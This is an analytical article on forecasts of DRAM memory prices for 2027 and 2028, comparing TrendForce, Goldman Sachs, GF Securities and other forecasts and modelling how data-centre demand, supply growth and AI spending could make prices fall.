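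すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) lists TrendForce's reasons for its new forecast. Supply-chain companies had been reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 since early in the fourth quarter. They worried that the US midterm results might slow data-centre building and that Nvidia might change how it finances smaller AI cloud companies. New US export rules also limit advanced AI chips for data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. TrendForce said DRAM purchasing had slowed only slightly so far, so the forecast depends more on the possible effects of these events than on effects already seen.

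| Forecast | Prices stop rising | Prices fall | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, October 2026 | Mid-2028 or later | | |
| TrendForce, 27 November, main case | Second half of 2027 | From Q1 2028 | |
| TrendForce, 27 November, weaker case | By Q3 2027 | From Q4 2027 | Larger in 2028 |
| Counterpoint, November | Around mid-2027 | | |
| GF Securities, November | Q3 2027 | 2028 | 25, 50 or 75% |
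| Goldman Sachs, November | | 2028 | 19% |

The GF Securities figures come from 金融界's *广发证券（香港）下调2027年DRAM合约价格涨幅预期* (2026), an AI-written summary of the broker's research. GF's main case for 2028 is the 50 per cent fall. The Goldman forecast comes from 张's *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (2026). Before November, Goldman had forecast a fall of only 5 per cent.

Sigmaintell and the memory makers forecast sales or supply rather than prices. Sigmaintell expects the memory market to grow through 2028 and perhaps shrink in 2029, Chiang reported. SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Micron's Mehrotra said in September that he could not see when supply and demand would return to balance.

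### How far apart the forecasts are

Goldman expects conventional DRAM prices to rise 32 per cent in 2027. This is much higher than the small quarterly rises TrendForce expects, mostly because Goldman compares one year's average price with the next. On TrendForce's figures, a price index of 100 in the last quarter of 2025 would reach about 408 by the last quarter of 2026 and average 320 over 2026. If it stayed at 408 throughout 2027, the yearly average would still rise by 27 per cent. Goldman's forecast therefore implies that prices in 2027 will average only about 4 per cent more than at the end of 2026.

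A yearly average understates how far prices have fallen by the end of the year. If prices are flat through 2027 and then fall by the same percentage every quarter, a 2028 average 19 per cent below 2027's means that prices fall about 8 per cent a quarter and end the year 29 per cent down. If GF's figures are also yearly averages, prices in its main case fall about 26 per cent a quarter and end the year 70 per cent down, which is the usual size of a bust.

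The forecast size of the shortage is a poor guide to price. Goldman expects a DRAM shortfall of 5.1 per cent in 2027 and 1.2 per cent in 2028, according to 김 (2026), in *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들*. TrendForce estimated the 2026 shortfall at 1 to 2 per cent. Prices soared that year even though the shortfall was about the same size as the one Goldman forecasts for 2028, when it expects prices to fall. Whether the shortage is growing or shrinking probably matters more than its size, since buyers who see it easing have less reason to stockpile.

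### What each forecaster stands to gain

The makers' warnings of a long shortage also help them sell long-term contracts. SK hynix had agreements with 14 customers by October, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会：DRAM和HBM产能售罄至2029年* (董, 2026).

SK hynix expects DRAM demand to grow by a percentage in the mid-20s in 2027, about as fast as TrendForce expects supply to grow, which doesn't suggest a widening gap between the two. However, SK hynix's figure may count only the demand that makers can meet, in which case it can't be used to measure the gap.

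Banks earn money from share trading and from companies that raise capital, so they can benefit from optimism about large companies. Goldman kept its "buy" rating on both Korean makers in November but cut its share-price target for Samsung by 30 per cent and for SK hynix by 43 per cent. Morgan Stanley had cut its own targets two weeks earlier, warning that new factories starting up from late 2027 could hurt profits from 2028. Those warnings deserve some weight because they went against the banks' usual incentive.

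TrendForce and Counterpoint sell research. A striking forecast brings them attention, but a reputation for favouring buyers or sellers would presumably drive away customers on the other side. They have less to gain from a particular forecast than RAM makers do, so they are more neutral but not necessarily more accurate.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The worst forecast was TrendForce's in September 2025. The firm's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) raised its estimates of server demand but still predicted a fall in prices in the first half of 2026, though a smaller one than before. Contract prices instead roughly tripled. TrendForce's October forecast for the fourth quarter was also far too low, though the firm warned that it would probably raise it again. TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) reports that first-quarter prices exceeded those in a scenario of unusually strong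 AI demand, which analysts had treated as the absolute ceiling.

Forecasts for the next quarter became reliable once the rise was well under way. The large errors came near the turning point, when forecasters were slow to see that the market had changed. Those forecasts were all too low, but later ones could be too high. A forecaster who underestimated a rise because demand changed quickly could underestimate a fall for the same reason.

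These forecasts covered only the next few quarters. Forecasts for 2028 extend further ahead, so "the first quarter of 2028" is best read as the middle of a wide range.

### How fast data centres have to keep buying

A simple model helps to compare the forecasts. Suppose makers sell 100 units of DRAM, of which data centres take 55 and everyone else takes 45. The 55 is close to the middle of the range estimated earlier from TrendForce's figures. If supply grows by 20 per cent, makers have 120 units the next year. For other buyers to get no more than their 45, data centres have to take 75, which is 36 per cent more than before:

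growth needed = growth in supply ÷ data centres' share = 20 ÷ 55 = 36%

If data centres buy less than 75 units, the rest goes to PC, phone and other buyers, and the price has to fall until they take it. The threshold changes with both assumptions:

| Data centres' share | Supply +15% | Supply +20% | Supply +25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 55% | 27% | 36% | 45% |
| 60% | 25% | 33% | 42% |

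The threshold drops as data centres take a larger share. After a year of 36 per cent growth they take 75 of 120 units, so their demand needs to grow by only 32 per cent the next year to absorb another 20 per cent rise in supply, although that is a larger increase in units, 24 instead of 20.

Growth of 36 per cent would be hard to achieve. Micron expects server shipments to rise by a high-teens percentage in 2027, according to 鲍. If they rise by 18 per cent, the average memory per server must also rise by about 16 per cent, but customers have been limiting it.

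Cloud companies' budgets may also be too small to buy 36 per cent more memory in 2027. SK hynix expects their capital spending to grow by more than 60 per cent that year, and TrendForce expects 50 per cent. If memory prices average 32 per cent more than in 2026, a company whose budget grows by 60 per cent can buy only 21 per cent more memory, unless it spends a larger share of its budget on memory. To buy 36 per cent more, a company that spent 40 per cent of its budget on memory in 2026 would have to spend 45 per cent, or 48 per cent if its budget grew by 50 per cent. HBM prices are expected to rise much faster than 32 per cent, so the share would have to increase by more than this.

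### Three ways prices could fall

The next table shows the model's results for a slowdown in AI demand, faster growth in supply, and a collapse in AI spending. The model assumes that data centres don't respond to price. For other buyers, it uses two price elasticities of demand: 0.15, which fits 2026, and 0.3, which allows for adjustment over a year or more.

| Case | Data centres buy | Supply | Left for others | Price change at 0.15 | Price change at 0.3 |
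|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 75 (+36%) | 120 | 45 | None | None |
| AI demand slows | 69 (+25%) | 120 | 51 | −58% | −35% |
| Supply grows faster | 75 (+36%) | 125 | 50 | −50% | −30% |
| AI spending collapses, makers stop expanding | 44 (−20%) | 100 | 56 | −77% | −52% |
| AI spending collapses, makers expand as planned | 44 (−20%) | 120 | 76 | −97% | −83% |

*AI demand slows.* Prices can fall by a third or more even while data centres are buying a quarter more memory than the year before. TrendForce predicted this kind of fall in both its November forecasts. In its main case, server shipments grow more slowly in 2028 while supply keeps rising. In its weaker case, the slowdown comes in 2027 and companies throughout the supply chain also cut their inventories, so prices start falling earlier, in the last quarter of that year.

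*Supply grows faster.* This could happen mainly in 2028 or later, because few new fabs will supply much before then. One exception is SK hynix's M15X, which the company expects to reach full capacity by the end of 2026 (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*), so its full output could reach buyers by about May 2027.

CXMT may matter more. Goldman assumes that CXMT's output will grow by 36 per cent in 2027 and 32 per cent in 2028. If CXMT makes a tenth of the world's bits, which is only a guess, growth of 36 per cent would add 3.6 per cent to world supply in 2027, compared with 2 per cent if it grew by 20 per cent. Goldman also expects CXMT to start supplying HBM in 2027, which would use some of its wafers.

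SK hynix says it will install machines according to demand, so makers could slow this kind of fall in prices by leaving factory space empty. CXMT has less reason to do this while it is trying to gain market share.

*A collapse in AI spending* could happen at any time and would bring the largest fall in prices. Spot prices would probably drop within weeks and contract prices within a quarter or two. In past busts, prices took between ten months and two years to reach the bottom.

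The 97 per cent fall in the table could not last. Micron's recent gross margin was 87 per cent, so an 87 per cent fall would bring the price down to the cost of production, and makers would cut output near that point. A fall of 65 to 85 per cent is more realistic and in line with past busts.

High margins could also delay production cuts. Goldman estimated that if prices fell as steeply as in recent severe downturns, Samsung would still have an operating margin of 35 per cent in 2028. Heavy losses forced makers to reduce output in 2023, but this time they could keep selling at a profit long after prices had halved.

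The model also helps explain why Goldman's and GF's forecasts differ so much. Only 1.4 extra units for other buyers would lower the price by 19 per cent at an elasticity of 0.15, and 4.9 extra units would lower it by 50 per cent. That 3.5-unit difference is smaller than the gap between KB's and TrendForce's forecasts of supply growth in 2027, so nobody can predict the balance of supply and demand closely enough to tell whether the fall will be mild or severe.

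### If buyers want much more than they can get

So far the model assumes that data centres get all the memory they want at current prices. If they don't, some of the extra supply will go to orders that makers couldn't fill before, so demand can grow more slowly and still absorb it all. Suppose data centres buy 55 units but want 60. Demand then has to grow by only 25 per cent, from 60 to 75, to absorb the extra supply.

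| Data centres' unmet demand | Growth in demand below which the price falls |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 1 unit | 34% |
| 5 units | 25% |
| 10 units | 15% |
| 20 units | 0% |
| 55 units | −32% |

The last row assumes that demand is twice supply for all data-centre memory, in which case AI demand could fall by almost a third without lowering the price. SK hynix, however, said only that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. HBM is about 9 per cent of DRAM bits, so if every HBM maker were in the same position, unmet demand would be about 9 units and the threshold would be 17 per cent. Some of that HBM demand may also be duplicate requests, since a customer short of HBM has good reason to ask all three makers.

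GF estimates that Chinese companies cut orders equal to about 1 per cent of world DRAM demand. North American companies bought what they gave up, so unmet demand was at least about 1 per cent of the total. Goldman's projected shortfall for 2027 would put it at about 5 per cent. Across that range, prices would start to fall if growth in data-centre demand dropped below a threshold of between 25 and 34 per cent.

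Unmet demand also shrinks when prices rise, even if no new factory opens. A buyer who wanted 60 units at last quarter's price may want only 58 at this quarter's higher price.

### Other assumptions that change the result

Demand from PC and phone buyers may fall in 2027, as IDC expects. If consumer demand at current prices stays the same, data-centre demand has to grow by 36 per cent to keep the price from falling. That figure rises to 40 per cent if consumers want 5 per cent less, and drops to 32 per cent if they want 5 per cent more. Consumers therefore influence the price less than AI does, but a weak year for phones could still make prices fall in a market that was close to balance.

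A drop in HBM orders would have an unusually large effect on memory supply, because HBM takes about three times as many wafers per bit as conventional DRAM. If AI companies cancel 3 units of HBM, makers can use the same wafers for about 9 units of conventional DRAM, so total supply rises by about 6 units. The extra DDR5 would take about five months to reach buyers, and makers might leave some lines idle instead of producing more.

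In the collapse case, take-or-pay contracts would delay the fall in prices only if data centres had committed to buying more than the 44 units they still want. Goldman estimates that conventional DRAM prices would have to fall 32 to 54 per cent below its main forecast over two years before customers had a real financial reason to break their agreements. Prices would probably fall that far in a collapse, but not in a modest slowdown.

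### How a fall reaches the shops

Jakobi writes that lower contract prices usually take several months to reach shops, but gives no figures from earlier falls. The delay is plausible because a module brand first uses up the chips it bought at the old price, then builds and ships new kits, and the shop sells its older stock before the new kits. If the brand holds eight weeks of chips, production and shipping take four weeks, and the shop has four weeks of stock, the delay is about four months.

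Competition can shorten the delay, because a shop that expects prices to fall has a reason to sell its stock before rivals receive cheaper kits. Sellers may still cut prices more slowly than they raised them, because they would lose money on stock they already own. When prices were rising, they gained by charging more for such stock, which is one reason kit prices tripled within a quarter.

In TrendForce's main forecast, shop prices would start falling in spring or summer 2028. In its weaker case, they could start falling a few months earlier.

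The fall in kit prices could be delayed further because kits are cheap relative to the benchmark contract price. At the October benchmark, the chips in a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit cost more than the cheapest finished kit, and the benchmark would have to drop 48 per cent to close that gap. As kit makers' old stock and old deals run out, kit prices could stay level or even rise while the contract price falls.

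Laptop buyers may see the fall in RAM prices as more memory rather than a lower laptop price. Manufacturers reduced the memory in some models instead of raising the price by the full amount, and they could reverse that first, for example by going from 8 to 16 gigabytes at the same price.

### Whether prices return to 2025 levels

TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* cites an analyst who thinks a return to "pre-AI pricing" is possible. For the cheapest kits, that would mean an 83 per cent fall, from about $435 to $72. The DDR5 benchmark chip would have to fall by the same percentage to return to its October 2025 price.

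In GF's most pessimistic case for the makers, its reference price would fall 75 per cent, from $16 to $4 a gigabyte, or 50 cents a gigabit. That is close to the October 2025 benchmark of 54 cents but about twice the November 2024 price. The comparison is rough because the benchmark chip cost about $26 a gigabyte in October 2026, well above GF's $16 reference price for 2027.

Production costs don't prevent a return to the old prices. Micron's total costs rose only 10 per cent in the year to spring 2026, when it was shipping somewhat more memory, so its cost per bit can't have risen much. Costs may rise later, as makers pay for new buildings and get smaller gains from each new process node. The long-run price depends on those costs and on the profit margin that makers can keep:

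price compared with 2025 = change in cost per bit × (1 − margin in 2025) ÷ (1 − future margin)

In the spring of 2025 Micron's phone and PC division had a gross margin of 24 per cent.

| Future gross margin | Price compared with spring 2025, same cost per bit | Price if cost per bit is 20% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1.0 times | 1.2 times |
| 40% | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
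| 60% | 1.9 times | 2.3 times |

TechInsights reports a growing expectation that memory makers' operating margins will settle above the average of past cycles. At a gross margin of 50 per cent, a kit that used to cost $72 would settle at about $110 to $130. Prices could briefly fall further, to 2025 levels or lower, in another glut like that of 2023, when makers sold memory below cost.

### Signs of a turn, in order

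Smaller increases still leave prices rising, as GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) points out, so they don't help buyers on their own. The next table lists more useful signs in the order they should appear if AI demand weakens.

| Sign | Late 2026 | What would point to a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' orders | North American companies took the DRAM that Chinese companies gave up | Cancelled orders find no other buyer at the going price |
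| Buyers' stocks | Buyers of consumer DRAM are using up stock | Server makers do the same |
| Spot prices | DDR5 chips cost about $60, against $52 on contract | The spot price stays below the contract price for several weeks |
| Makers' stocks | Two to four weeks in mid-2026, against a normal four to five | More than five weeks |
| Contract prices | Still rising | A flat quarter, then a fall |
| Shop prices | $430–440 for the cheapest 32-gigabyte DDR5-6000 kits | Several brands cut prices for two or three months in a row |

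The figures for makers' inventories are Goldman Sachs estimates for Samsung and SK hynix from an August 2026 note. They cover flash as well as DRAM, so a flash glut could raise the total while DRAM was still scarce.

Buyers' stocks are harder to observe than prices but could give an earlier warning. *Passive Buyer Strategies Drive DRAM Contract Prices Down Across the Board* (TrendForce, December 2024) forecast that conventional DRAM contract prices would fall 8 to 13 per cent the next quarter, partly because laptop makers had stockpiled early and were running down their stocks. By late 2026, only buyers of consumer memory had started doing the same. Their purchases are too small to bring down prices across the market unless server makers follow.

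A fall in shop prices can be a misleading sign that demand is weakening, as it was in spring 2026. TrendForce's *DDR5 Retail Prices Pullback Amid Market Correction* (2026) judged that fall to be short-term and limited to consumers, PC Gamer reported. The cloud companies' orders had not weakened, so a fall in shop prices is stronger evidence of a wider decline when the earlier signs have already appeared.

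If extra supply causes the fall, the first signs are instead new cleanrooms and machine deliveries, followed by rising inventories at the memory makers, while cloud companies may still be ordering more than ever. In either sequence, the makers would cut spending on machines near the end. That cut would have little effect on prices that year, but it would be an early sign of the next shortage.
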